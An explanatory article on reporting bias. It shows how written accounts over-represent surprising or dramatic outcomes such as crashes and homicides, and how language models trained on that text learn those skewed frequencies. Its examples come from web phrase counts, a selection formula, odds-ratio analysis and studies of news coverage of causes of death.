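# Reporting bias in text and what language models learn about the outcomes of actions

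## What reporting bias is and why it affects language models

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Writers leave out what everyone expects and record what seems worth telling, so the number of written accounts of an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. This affects language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn about the world mostly from text.

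Phrase counts from web text give an idea of how large reporting bias is. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked up phrases in a table that Google had compiled from about a trillion words of web text, circa 2006. "Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Someone who judged punctuality only from these counts would conclude that people and trains are late 94% of the time.

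The phrase count is a little misleading because "it was late" usually refers to the hour. But Gordon and Van Durme also had figures from Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims, mostly from books, news and blogs. Knext derived the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times, and that a person may be on time 14 times. These counts exclude references to the hour, and the gap is even wider, though some of the increase probably comes from the program's own filtering of claims. A full model of reporting bias would need real-world frequencies for everything one hopes to learn from text, and Gordon and Van Durme did not have these, even for arrivals. They set out to show that the bias exists, and for that it is enough to know that people are not late fifteen times as often as they are on time.

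### Actions, outcomes and properties

Their definition covers knowledge of how often actions and events occur, how likely particular outcomes are, and how common properties are. Lateness is an example of an event. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives a starker example: a person dying is more likely to turn up in a corpus (a body of text) than a person breathing, even though breathing is the more plausible event. For properties, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that "yellow banana" is a less likely word pair than "green banana", because nobody needs to mention that a banana is yellow.

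Gordon and Van Durme's example of an outcome is a dropped glass, which may break. It is hard to estimate from text how often this happens, because the fall and its result often appear in different sentences, and a table of short phrases cannot connect them. Outcomes are therefore the hardest of the three to measure at scale.

Text frequency is the right measure for some purposes. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in text, not how often cats meow. Reporting bias becomes a problem when someone uses the text frequency to estimate how often cats meow.

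### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which may be a piece of a word). During training, a program gives the model passages from a very large corpus and calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that really comes next. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the rest of the corpus.

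To see what this rewards, take a simplified corpus in which "late" follows the words "the train was" 94% of the time and "on time" follows them the other 6%. If the model gives "late" the probability q, its average penalty is

L(q) = −0.94 ln q − 0.06 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.94, where it comes to about 0.23. Now let the real railway run late on 10% of its trips. A model that put q at 0.10, and so had the railway exactly right, would pay about 2.17, more than nine times as much, and training would push it away from the correct figure. The 10% appears nowhere in the formula. A punctual train that nobody wrote about adds no term to the sum, while a delay that forty newspapers covered adds forty.

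For any passage, a model gets the lowest possible training penalty by reproducing the corpus's own next-word frequencies (Izzo, 2026, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*). Each frequency is the number of times the passage occurs with a given next word, divided by the number of times the passage occurs at all. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reach the same conclusion by showing that the training penalty equals a measure of the distance between the model's distribution and that of the data, plus a constant. They add that the model's probabilities are well calibrated (what it rates at 70% is right 70% of the time) when the training data are representative of the task. Text with reporting bias doesn't meet that condition.

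Training pushes a model's next-word probabilities toward the frequencies in its training text, but a given model may not match them. Izzo compared the two in Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. The models have up to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. He drew a sample balanced across short and long, rare and common passages. For 20% of the sample, the model's probabilities matched the corpus almost perfectly, while the rest included a long tail of large mismatches. Many of the worst mismatches were harmless, because the passage occurred only once or twice in the corpus and the model had not memorised the one continuation that appeared there.

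Passages that occurred at least 10,000 times and still fitted badly are harder to reconcile with the simple account. Among common passages, the fit was worse the more open the next word was (a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model), although it was better for longer passages. What happens after an action is often open in this way. Izzo could also only test passages that occur in the training text, whereas a question about a particular plan will usually be new, so the model has to generalise from related passages. Text frequency is therefore the right first guess at what a model has learned about an outcome, but it can be wrong.

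Chatbots also go through post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as refining a base model that learned the distribution of language in a large corpus during pretraining. Post-training shapes how the model answers questions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Xie and colleagues stress that this happens however rare the response was in the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models that answered directly were well calibrated on question-answering tests and that, as expected, instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. A chatbot's numbers therefore reflect both text frequencies and whatever was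 rewarded. The theory does not settle whether this mixture is closer to the truth about the world than the text was.

### Four quantities that can all differ

An invented example illustrates four quantities that need to be kept separate. In one year, 1,000 companies move their customer database to a new server, and 20 of them have an outage. Sixty of the companies publish an account of the move, and 15 of those accounts describe an outage. A researcher then gives a language model the opening words "Last weekend we moved our database to a new server, and" and adds up the probabilities of all the continuations that report an outage. Finally, she asks a chatbot built on the same model how likely such a move is to cause an outage.

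| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World frequency | Share of real occurrences of the action that lead to the outcome | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Text frequency | Share of written accounts of the action in which the outcome appears | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Completion probability | Probability the model gives to the outcome as the next words of a text | 15% |
| Stated estimate | Number the model gives when someone asks how likely the outcome is | 5% |

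Only the step from 2% to 25% is reporting bias. The completion probability might fall to 15% because the model blends the published accounts with manuals and advertisements, in which moves go smoothly. The stated estimate might be lower still because some of those manuals include failure rates, or because post-training favoured a reassuring tone. With other prompts or another model, the numbers could be in a different order, and a stated estimate close to 2% would not show that the completion probability was free of reporting bias.

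Completion probabilities need careful interpretation because one outcome can be worded in many ways. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates this with two phrases for the same medical judgement. One prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The total is 0.60 both times, but anyone who tracked only the first phrase would think the model had changed its assessment. In real models, the total may not stay constant. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as a teacher buying a laptop and an instructor purchasing a computer. Human plausibility ratings for such pairs correlated at 0.90, while the scores of five language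 models correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56. The newest of those models dates from 2023, but their age doesn't affect the conclusion that the raw probability of a description can't stand in for the plausibility of the event, because that probability always depends partly on the wording.

A probability that the model prints as its answer is a separate measurement from the completion probability. Dixon does not assume that the two are equal, or that either equals the probability of the real state of affairs, and there is evidence that the two differ. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) took world frequencies from ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, work and crime, and questioned the same models in two ways. In the first, they asked, for instance, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and measured the probabilities the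 model gave to the answers "yes" and "no". In the second, they asked the model for the probability directly, with bands of five percentage points as the options. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every answer an equal chance and 100 is statistically indistinguishable from the survey. In the simpler set of tasks, the best models averaged 22 by the first method and 41 by the second.

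Both scores are poor, and they concern facts about populations, not results of actions. Still, a researcher who used only one of the methods would have formed a different opinion of the same models. Instruction-tuning made no consistent difference here, which seems slightly at odds with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues. But their test measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while this one measures whether the model has learned the population figures at all.

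### Why outcomes matter most

Reporting bias does limited harm when it skews how text describes a property such as colour. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* sets colours aside because models that learn from images and captions perform well on them. These models can combine "yellow" and "banana" because each is common on its own. People can also check the colour by looking at a banana.

When a manager asks a model what will happen if the company moves its database, or a software assistant proposes the move and describes the likely consequences, someone has to approve or refuse it before the outcome can be observed. If the model estimates a 25% chance of failure when such moves actually fail 2% of the time, the manager may turn down a safe change. If failures go unreported, the model underestimates the risk instead, and she may approve a risky change. Experience corrects these errors slowly,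 because a refused move produces no outcome to compare with the estimate, and a single move would probably succeed whether the chance of failure was 2% or 25%.

She first needs the base rate, which is the world frequency of the outcome in a defined class of cases, before anything is known about the individual case. It is 2% for all 1,000 moves, and might be 8% for moves by companies without a tested backup. In a medical example from Plečko and colleagues, a woman with persistent fatigue gives her age (45) and body mass index (29), says she doesn't smoke, and asks for the baseline probability that she has diabetes. Her symptoms and any test results should then move that figure up or down. If the model takes its starting figure from written accounts of tired people who turned out to have diabetes, it will start from the wrong figure even if it reasons soundly about the rest of her case.

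### Falsehood and confounding

Reporting bias can occur even when everything written is true. If a fact-checker confirmed all 15 outage reports in the example, the text frequency would still be 25%. Untrue text is a separate problem. Knext, the program behind the second pair of lateness counts, extracted the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth as well as the correct one. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such mistakes to misread negations or to inaccurate or fantastical sources.

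Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on error-free text can still produce falsehoods. This is clearest for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors involve individual facts that the text rarely mentions, whereas reporting bias distorts proportions and can do so even when the text mentions every outage a hundred times.

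Confounding is a separate problem from reporting bias, and arises when the action and the outcome share a cause. Companies whose old server is failing are more likely to move their database, and also more likely to have an outage that month whether or not they move it. A complete register of all 1,000 moves would contain no reporting bias and would correctly show outages after 2% of them, but the failing servers would have caused some of those outages anyway. The world frequency measures how often an outcome follows an action, so estimating the action's effect also requires knowing how often the outcome would have happened without it.

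Plečko and colleagues base this distinction on the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, under which observed frequencies alone do not determine the effects of an intervention. They also conclude that if a model has the observed frequencies wrong, correct causal assumptions do not guarantee correct answers about interventions. Removing the reporting bias would lower the manager's estimate from 25% to 2%, but she would still need to know how many of those companies were about to lose their server anyway.

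## How selective reporting changes an estimated outcome probability

When people are more likely to write about an action if it had a certain outcome, that outcome is more frequent in text than in the world. The size of the difference depends on how much more likely they are to write about it, and a formula for the difference follows from simple counting.

### The selection formula

Suppose that people take some action N times and that it leads to a given outcome in a share p of cases, which is the world frequency. An occurrence with the outcome gets r₁ mentions on average, and an occurrence without it gets r₀. The corpus then contains N·p·r₁ mentions with the outcome and N·(1 − p)·r₀ without it. To get the text frequency q, divide the mentions with the outcome by all the mentions. N cancels:

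q = p·r₁ / (p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀)

The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₀

The last term, r₁/r₀, is the reporting ratio. It is the average number of mentions per occurrence with the outcome, divided by the average number per occurrence without it. The odds of the outcome in text equal the odds in the world times this ratio.

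In the invented example of 1,000 database moves, the 20 outages led to 15 accounts, or 0.75 each, and the 980 uneventful moves led to 45 accounts, or about 0.046 each. The reporting ratio is a little over 16. Multiplying the world odds of an outage, 20 to 980, by that ratio gives odds of 1 to 3, which matches the text frequency of 25%.

The reporting ratio multiplies odds, so its effect on a probability depends on how common the outcome is in the world. A ratio of 16 raises a world frequency of 0.1% to a text frequency of about 1.6%, roughly sixteen times as high, but raises 50% only to 94%.

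Statisticians have long used a more general version of this formula. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by Ronald Fisher. In Rao's version, the probability of finding a value in the record is its probability in the world times a weight, divided by the average weight. Rao first treats the weight as the chance of being recorded, which lies between 0 and 1, then allows any non-negative weight with a finite average. Modeling reporting bias requires weights above 1 because a single famous failure can get thousands of mentions. The average can also obscure very uneven coverage. If 99 failures get one mention each and the hundredth gets 9,901, then r₁ is 100, but nearly all the mentions of failure in the corpus concern one case.

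A weight can also be zero. Rao's example is families in which both parents carry a gene for albinism without being albino themselves. If they have no albino child, nobody can tell them from other families, so these cases never enter the record. (Effect sizes in science suffer a similar truncation if journals print only significant results.)

### Winning a race

Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" 66,011 times in Google's table of web phrases and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Wins make up 86% of the total, or odds of about 6.3 to 1. In a race with ten entrants and one winner, a random entrant has a 10% chance of winning, or odds of 1 to 9. Dividing the odds in the text by the odds in the race gives a reporting ratio of about 57, so each win would get about 57 times as many mentions as each loss.

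That figure depends on several simplifications. Gordon and Van Durme had no count of real races or entrants, and the phrases cover elections as well as foot races. The ratio would be 6.3 with two entrants per race and about 627 with a hundred. Counting phrases also differs from counting accounts of races, because many web pages may repeat one victory and "won the race" also occurs in sentences about someone who didn't win.

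The calculation also assumes that people would write "lost the race" about everyone who didn't win. Gordon and Van Durme found another 22,512 matches for milder phrases such as "took part in the race" and "entered the race". If all of these referred to people who didn't win, wins would make up 67% of the total and the reporting ratio for ten entrants would fall to 18. Some of those people probably did win, so the ratio should be somewhat higher than 18. The exact ratio is uncertain, but there is little doubt that wins are overreported, because a race with one winner and at least two entrants can't have more winners than losers.

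The Academy Awards are a clearer example because the number of competitors is easier to determine. "Won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times. A category with five nominees has five nominations for every win, so there are nearly 17 times as many mentions per win as per nomination.

### How genre can reverse the error

Gordon and Van Durme hypothesized that reporting bias varies by genre. For instance, they expected sports pages to over-report sport relative to crime, and the *Wall Street Journal* to over-report other things. They didn't measure this variation, but the formula shows how much it could matter.

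Suppose a software upgrade fails 2% of the time. All numbers in this example are invented. Tutorials mostly describe upgrades that worked, so suppose a success is ten times as likely as a failure to lead to a tutorial. People write incident reports because something went wrong, so suppose a failure is 200 times as likely as a success to lead to one. A manager approves upgrades only if the chance of failure is below 5%.

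| What the manager reads | Reporting ratio for failure | Share of accounts with a failure | Decision under the 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A complete log of all runs | 1 | 2% | Approve |
| Tutorials | 0.1 | 0.2% | Approve |
| Incident reports | 200 | 80% | Refuse |

Tutorials lead her to the right decision here only because the upgrade happens to be safe. With a reporting ratio of 0.1, failures stay below 5% of accounts until the world frequency of failure reaches about 34%, so she would also approve an upgrade that failed in three runs out of ten. With incident reports, the same 5% limit would lead her to refuse any upgrade that failed more often than about once in 3,800 runs, or 0.03%.

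Reading both genres cancels the errors only by luck. If a tenth of the accounts are incident reports and the rest are tutorials, failures appear in about 8% of them and she refuses the upgrade. She would arrive at 2% if about one account in 45 were an incident report, but she couldn't tell that this was the right mix without already knowing the true failure rate. A language model's training corpus also mixes genres, and nobody chose the proportions to make failure rates accurate.

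Real collections of incident reports can understate the rate of one outcome and overstate the rate of another. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send NASA confidential accounts of safety problems through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to *Business Rules*, a Federal Aviation Administration guide to the data, all reports are voluntary and less than 20% of those submitted enter the database. The system doesn't process reports of accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board instead. For accidents, r₁ is therefore zero, and the database would give an accident rate of zero however many aircraft crashed. The system does accept reports of near mid-air collisions, but the database presumably overstates their rate, because few pilots would report a flight on which nothing happened.

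### Why more text does not help

Anyone who knew the reporting ratio could run the formula backwards and recover the world frequency, though estimating that ratio takes data from outside the accounts themselves. The accounts alone fit every possible world frequency. To prove this, take any text frequency q and any candidate p, both strictly between 0 and 1, and set the reporting ratio to

R = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

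This is always a positive, finite number, and putting it into the selection formula gives back exactly q. If failures appear in 80% of accounts, for example, all of these combinations fit equally well:

| World frequency of failure | Reporting ratio needed for a text frequency of 80% |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3,996 |
| 2% | 196 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

Collecting more accounts only makes the estimate of q more precise. If each account were an independent draw, the margin of error around 80% would be about 8 percentage points with a hundred accounts and less than a tenth of a point with a million, but neither sample would move the estimate toward 2%. The larger sample would also make a reader who mistakes q for p more confident in a figure that is 78 points too high. Someone with good reason to put the reporting ratio between 50 and 500 could narrow the world frequency to between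 0.8% and 7.4%, but that range still includes the manager's 5% limit.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove the same point by constructing two worlds that produce identical records. For example, suppose an action fails half the time in one world, where failures have an 80% chance of being recorded and successes have a 20% chance. In the other world, the action fails 80% of the time, and failures and successes are equally likely to be recorded. Failures make up 80% of the record in both worlds, so no method can determine from the record alone which world produced it.

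They also prove that, without further assumptions or outside data, the world frequency can be recovered if and only if the chance that an occurrence of the action is recorded doesn't depend on its outcome. Heavy coverage of an action therefore doesn't bias the estimate by itself. If people wrote about database moves ten times as much as printer installations, whatever the result, the estimated share of database moves that failed would still be correct.

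Extra assumptions can sometimes correct a biased estimate. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) makes this point about studies of women's labour supply, where the outcome affects who enters the data. The best-known correction in economics, by James Heckman, assumes linear relationships and normally distributed variation. A count of failures and successes alone has no such structure on which to base a correction.

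Occasionally, some data survive on the missing cases. Rao describes studies of skulls from ancient graves in which researchers could measure the capacity only of unbroken skulls. They predicted the capacity of the broken ones from the lengths and breadths they could still measure. In at least two collections, the broken skulls turned out to be larger on average, so the intact ones understated the capacity of the original population. No similar check is possible for an upgrade that nobody wrote about, because the corpus contains no record of it.

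Some experimental evidence suggests that scale doesn't make up for omissions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs. Larger models and more data didn't improve performance on spatial relations such as "left of", or on telling whether a photograph showed the moment before or after an event. Captions seldom mention either. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on three of the four skills tested and left the fourth below chance. This is consistent with the argument that a larger corpus has the same kinds of omissions. But several commercial models with undisclosed training data did far better. The tests also concerned whether the text covered something at all, so they don't directly measure skewed outcome frequencies.

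The proof assumes that individual accounts are the only evidence, but a language model's training corpus may also contain a sentence such as "about 2% of these upgrades fail", written by someone who had the complete log. A model that learned from that sentence could give the right answer despite the 80%. More text can therefore help if it adds statistics, but more stories of the same kind do not.

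### What survives when two actions are compared

Text with reporting bias can still help a manager choose between two actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people run upgrade A and upgrade B 20,000 times each. They write a report on every failure but on only one success in 200.

| | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in the world | 400 of 20,000 (2%) | 200 of 20,000 (1%) |
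| Accounts of failures | 400 | 200 |
| Accounts of successes | 98 | 99 |
| Share of accounts with a failure | 80% | 67% |

The risk difference, which is A's failure rate minus B's, grows from 1 percentage point in the world to 13 in the text. The risk ratio, which is A's failure rate divided by B's, shrinks from 2 to 1.2. But the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with A divided by the odds of failure with B, is 2.02 in both. It doesn't change because, by the selection formula, reporting multiplies both odds by 200, and this factor cancels in the ratio.

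Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies. To look for causes of a rare disease such as pancreatic cancer, they recruit people who have it and people who don't, then compare their past exposures. The share of participants with cancer depends on how the researchers recruited, so it doesn't measure anyone's risk. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (Coston and Kennedy, 2022) explains that this design does not determine the average risk difference or risk ratio, but does determine the odds ratio within a group of similar people. Coston and Kennedy credit the argument to Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who showed in 1951 that the odds ratio is symmetric, meaning it is the same whether calculated from the outcomes of each action or from the actions behind each outcome. In the table, the ratio of A to B is 2 to 1 among the failures and 98 to 99 among the successes.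 Dividing the first ratio by the second again gives 2.02. Reporting only one success in 200 reduces the number of successes by the same factor for both upgrades, so the ratio among the successes stays at 98 to 99.

If the manager knows that failures are rare in the world, she can also conclude that A fails about twice as often as B, because the odds ratio is then close to the risk ratio. She still couldn't apply her 5% limit. Failure rates of 2% and 1%, both within the limit, give an odds ratio of 2.02, and so do rates of 20% and 11%, both above it.

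She also has to compare similar cases. Coston and Kennedy give an example with equal numbers of women and men, in which a treatment cuts the odds of an outcome by a factor of 45 in each group but by a factor of only about 30 in the whole population. This happens because the population odds ratio isn't a simple average of the group odds ratios. A corpus adds another difficulty, since the mix of cases in its accounts differs from the mix in the world. In the example, the geometric mean of the group odds ratios is 45. But when the group odds ratios differ, their geometric mean depends on how often the outcome occurs in the world, which is unknown, so Coston and Kennedy calculate it for a range of assumed frequencies.

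### When reporting also depends on the action

The comparison of A and B worked because they had the same reporting ratio. In general, applying the selection formula to each action and dividing gives

odds ratio in text = odds ratio in the world × (reporting ratio for A ÷ reporting ratio for B)

Jiang and Ding (2016) give a short proof of an equivalent result in *The Directions of Selection Bias*. If reporting depends on the outcome alone, the term in brackets is 1 and the odds ratio is unchanged. The odds ratio is also unchanged if A gets ten times as much coverage as B regardless of the outcome, because that raises r₁ and r₀ for A by the same factor.

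*Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) concludes, more strictly, that the odds ratio can't be recovered if both the action and the outcome affect which cases enter the data. The two positions are compatible because two reporting ratios may happen to be equal, even though a diagram of what influences what can't guarantee that they are.

Actions that differ greatly in newsworthiness seem unlikely to have equal reporting ratios. Gordon and Van Durme compared phrase counts with US transport statistics for 2006. Dividing their figures gives about 0.4 mentions of a car crash or accident for each actual car crash, 2.7 for each motorcycle crash and 7,276 for each plane crash. The mentions also cover crashes in other years and countries, so these aren't true rates, but that is unlikely to explain why the figure for planes is about 18,000 times the figure for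 cars. The figures are values of r₁ only. Calculating reporting ratios would also require knowing how often people write about a drive or flight on which nothing went wrong.

Unequal reporting ratios can reverse the ranking of two upgrades by risk. Suppose that each failure of B, a fashionable new upgrade, gets 200 times as many mentions as each success, while for the familiar A the factor is only 50. A still fails 2% of the time and B 1%, but failures now appear in 51% of the accounts of A and 67% of the accounts of B, so B looks riskier even though it is safer.

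The direction of the error is sometimes predictable even when its size isn't. Jiang and Ding show that if the action and the outcome both make a case more likely to enter the data, and having both adds nothing beyond their separate effects, the odds ratio in the data is no higher than the true one. In their example, a study of sudden infant death, the odds ratio for mothers who had taken antibiotics during pregnancy was 1.42. If antibiotic use and the baby's death each made a mother more likely to be in the study, and did not reinforce each other, the true odds ratio was at least 1.42. Similarly, publicity about A might lead many more people to describe an uneventful upgrade but hardly affect reports of failures, which people were likely to write anyway. A would then look safer relative to B than it is.

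### Why random assignment does not remove the bias

Random assignment deals with confounders such as the failing servers in the database example. If a lottery had decided which companies moved, failing servers would have been about equally common in both groups, and a clear difference in outages would have been an effect of the move.

But the lottery doesn't remove reporting bias, because it takes place before the outcome and people decide what to write afterwards. The table of upgrades A and B doesn't specify who chose which upgrade. If a coin toss had assigned the upgrade in each of the 40,000 runs, the counts could have been the same, and failures would still have appeared in 80% and 67% of the accounts. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise distinguish confounding from selection bias, which arises when the action or the outcome affects which cases enter the data. Their example is a study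 of job training in which people with higher incomes report their earnings more often. Assigning the training places by lottery wouldn't make low earners more willing to report theirs.

Selection can even create an apparent difference where none exists. Jiang and Ding cite Joseph Berkson's example of two diseases that are unrelated in the population but occur together unusually often among hospital patients, because both affect who is admitted. Similarly, suppose a coin toss decides between A and B, and both fail 1% of the time. With reporting ratios of 50 for A and 200 for B, failures would appear in 34% of the accounts of A and 67% of the accounts of B. A reader who knew about the coin toss might be especially confident that B was worse.

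Selection before an experiment causes a different problem. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) points out that even randomising within a selected subgroup can't fully remove selection bias, because it doesn't change how people entered the subgroup. For example, a trial of an upgrade among volunteers with good backups may estimate the outcomes correctly for those volunteers but not for everyone else. If people then write up only the runs that went badly, their accounts will be wrong about the volunteers too. The researcher can avoid this second error by counting every run she allocated, but someone who has read only those accounts can't.

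## Why surprising and dramatic outcomes are over-reported

The selection formula doesn't explain why a plane crash gets so many more mentions than a safe landing, but Gordon and Van Durme name two causes. Writers leave out what readers can work out for themselves, and they prefer subjects that interest people. Both make writers more likely to mention a crash, which is rare and frightening. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because newspapers cover some deaths far more than others that are about equally rare.

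### Leaving out what readers already know

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation follow a few cooperative rules. Rudinger (2017), in *Bias in Text*, quotes one of them, the maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, but no more so. In her example, someone asks a student what he is doing. "Reading a paper for class" follows the maxim. "Breathing, and occasionally blinking" might be just as true but isn't informative enough, and mentioning that the paper is poorly stapled would give more information than the question requires.

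People following the same maxim leave many outcomes out of text. Gordon and Van Durme note that people don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because paying for a book guarantees owning it. People do write "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because the crash might have left only a dent. Gordon and Van Durme therefore hypothesize that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say.

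Even a full account of an action may leave out its outcome. Someone who writes that she dropped a glass may not add that it broke, but if it survived she will probably say so, because readers would otherwise assume it broke. Gordon and Van Durme describe research on the same pattern in facts about people. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but is likely to mention it if the person was born in Egypt. A program that searches for explicit statements of outcomes would therefore miss many of the ordinary ones.

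To get an idea of how strong this effect could be, suppose that the chance of writers mentioning an outcome when it occurs is proportional to how surprising it is, measured as the negative logarithm of its world frequency. (A language model's training penalty has the same form.) For an outcome with world frequency p, the reporting ratio is ln p / ln(1 − p), and the selection formula gives the text frequency.

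| World frequency | Reporting ratio | Text frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 22 | 71% |
| 2% | 194 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 6,904 | 87% |

In this model, the rarer an outcome is, the larger its share of the accounts, so a reader who used the accounts to judge how common each outcome is would rank them in reverse order. Nobody has shown that people write this way, and surprise is probably only part of why they report an outcome.

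### Valued, trivial and obvious outcomes

People report even unsurprising outcomes if they value what is at stake. When forest fires sweep parts of California, accounts mention the homes destroyed and the people killed or injured, but few give the number of chipmunks. People also mention brown hair, though it is just as ordinary. It occurs 594,997 times in the web phrases that Gordon and Van Durme searched, compared with 382,989 times for red hair. Red hair is still mentioned far more than its share, given how few people have it.

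Conversely, an unusual outcome goes unreported if it is trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little to mention. A cyclist who describes a fall will talk about her broken wrist and leave out the scratch. Such outcomes can therefore be less frequent in text than in the world, even though they are rare.

Gordon and Van Durme also expect reporting bias to vary by genre, as in the invented example of tutorials and incident reports. Rudinger adds that writers assume different audiences know different things. A surgeon describing an operation to colleagues might not mention that the patient woke up afterwards, while a message to the family would probably begin with that.

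The last hypothesis concerns outcomes so basic that people rarely write them down. For example, someone who goes to the door is no longer at the table, and someone who reaches for a cup that is too far away doesn't get it. People know such things from birth or learn them by moving around before they can speak. Gordon and Van Durme give examples for all five hypotheses but don't test them.

### Murder, breathing and crashes

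Murder is rare and everyone breathes all day, yet in the web phrases "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times, nearly four times as often as "breathed", which occurs 725,034 times. The order reverses in the output of the claim-extraction program Knext, which produced 41,215 instances of the claim that a person may breathe and 16,890 of the claim that a person may murder someone. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences partly to filtering, since Knext discards claims about murder that lack a victim. Even so, Knext produced only about five claims about breathing for every two about murder.

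People breathe out about as often as they breathe in, but in the same data "inhaled" occurs 984,613 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times, a ratio of almost six to one. So the imbalance must come from how people write. Perhaps they mention inhaling more because it matters when someone inhales smoke or poison.

Gordon and Van Durme's crash data, which show far more mentions per crash for planes than for cars, also include the miles travelled. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures.

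| | Cars | Motorcycles | Planes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes in the US in 2006 | 4,341,688 | 101,474 | 83 |
| Miles travelled per crash | 387,562 | 122,209 | 79,746,988 |
| Mentions of a crash or accident in web text | 1,748,832 | 269,158 | 603,933 |
| Mentions per crash | 0.4 | 2.7 | 7,276 |
| Mentions per million miles | 1.0 | 22 | 91 |

Per mile traveled, cars crashed about 206 times as often as planes, but plane crashes got 88 times as many mentions per mile as car crashes. Someone who judged the danger of travel from these mentions would wrongly conclude that planes are more dangerous than cars.

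The mentions aren't limited to US crashes in 2006, and a few famous crashes may account for many of them, so 7,276 isn't the number of mentions for a typical plane crash. The 83 crashes include any event that damaged the plane, and many of these probably got little attention. The figures also don't separate the effect of surprise from that of severity. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, whereas many car crashes hurt nobody, so people would have reason to write more about plane crashes even if they were common.

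### Causes of death in the news

Comparing deaths with deaths removes much of this difference in severity. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) counted the deaths from 41 causes reported in their local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, during alternate months of 1975. In those 184 days, the newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, which killed more than 400 times as many Americans a year.

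The newspaper also reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave homicides 15 times as much space, even though homicide was 23% less common. That difference in frequency is too small to make homicide so much more surprising, and both are fatal. Readers may find homicide more interesting. Families and editors may also prefer to keep suicides out of print for privacy.

Combs and Slovic found a similar imbalance in 1979. According to a passage that *Charting Death* quotes, there were about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. The passage also states that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but this is probably a misprint for 100, because the official rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used give a ratio of 92. At that ratio, each homicide got nearly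 300 times as many articles as each death from disease.

Digital archives later allowed much larger counts. Isch's *Death in the news* compared monthly US deaths from 14 causes with coverage by major publishers from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that this collection contained 823,406 articles. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

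Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths with news coverage in 2023 for 15 causes that account for 76% of US deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this group but got 7% of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the *Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets divided their coverage in much the same way despite their different politics.

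These multiples overstate how much coverage each American death received. The search for homicide also matched articles about assault and violent crime, and the search for terrorism matched articles about extremism and hostages anywhere in the world (Acisu, 2025), but the death count included only the 16 people killed by terrorism in the United States. With so few deaths, one large attack could cut the multiple for terrorism to a fraction of its 2023 value. The choice of outlets seems to matter less, because a search of more than 200 US news sources gave similar shares.

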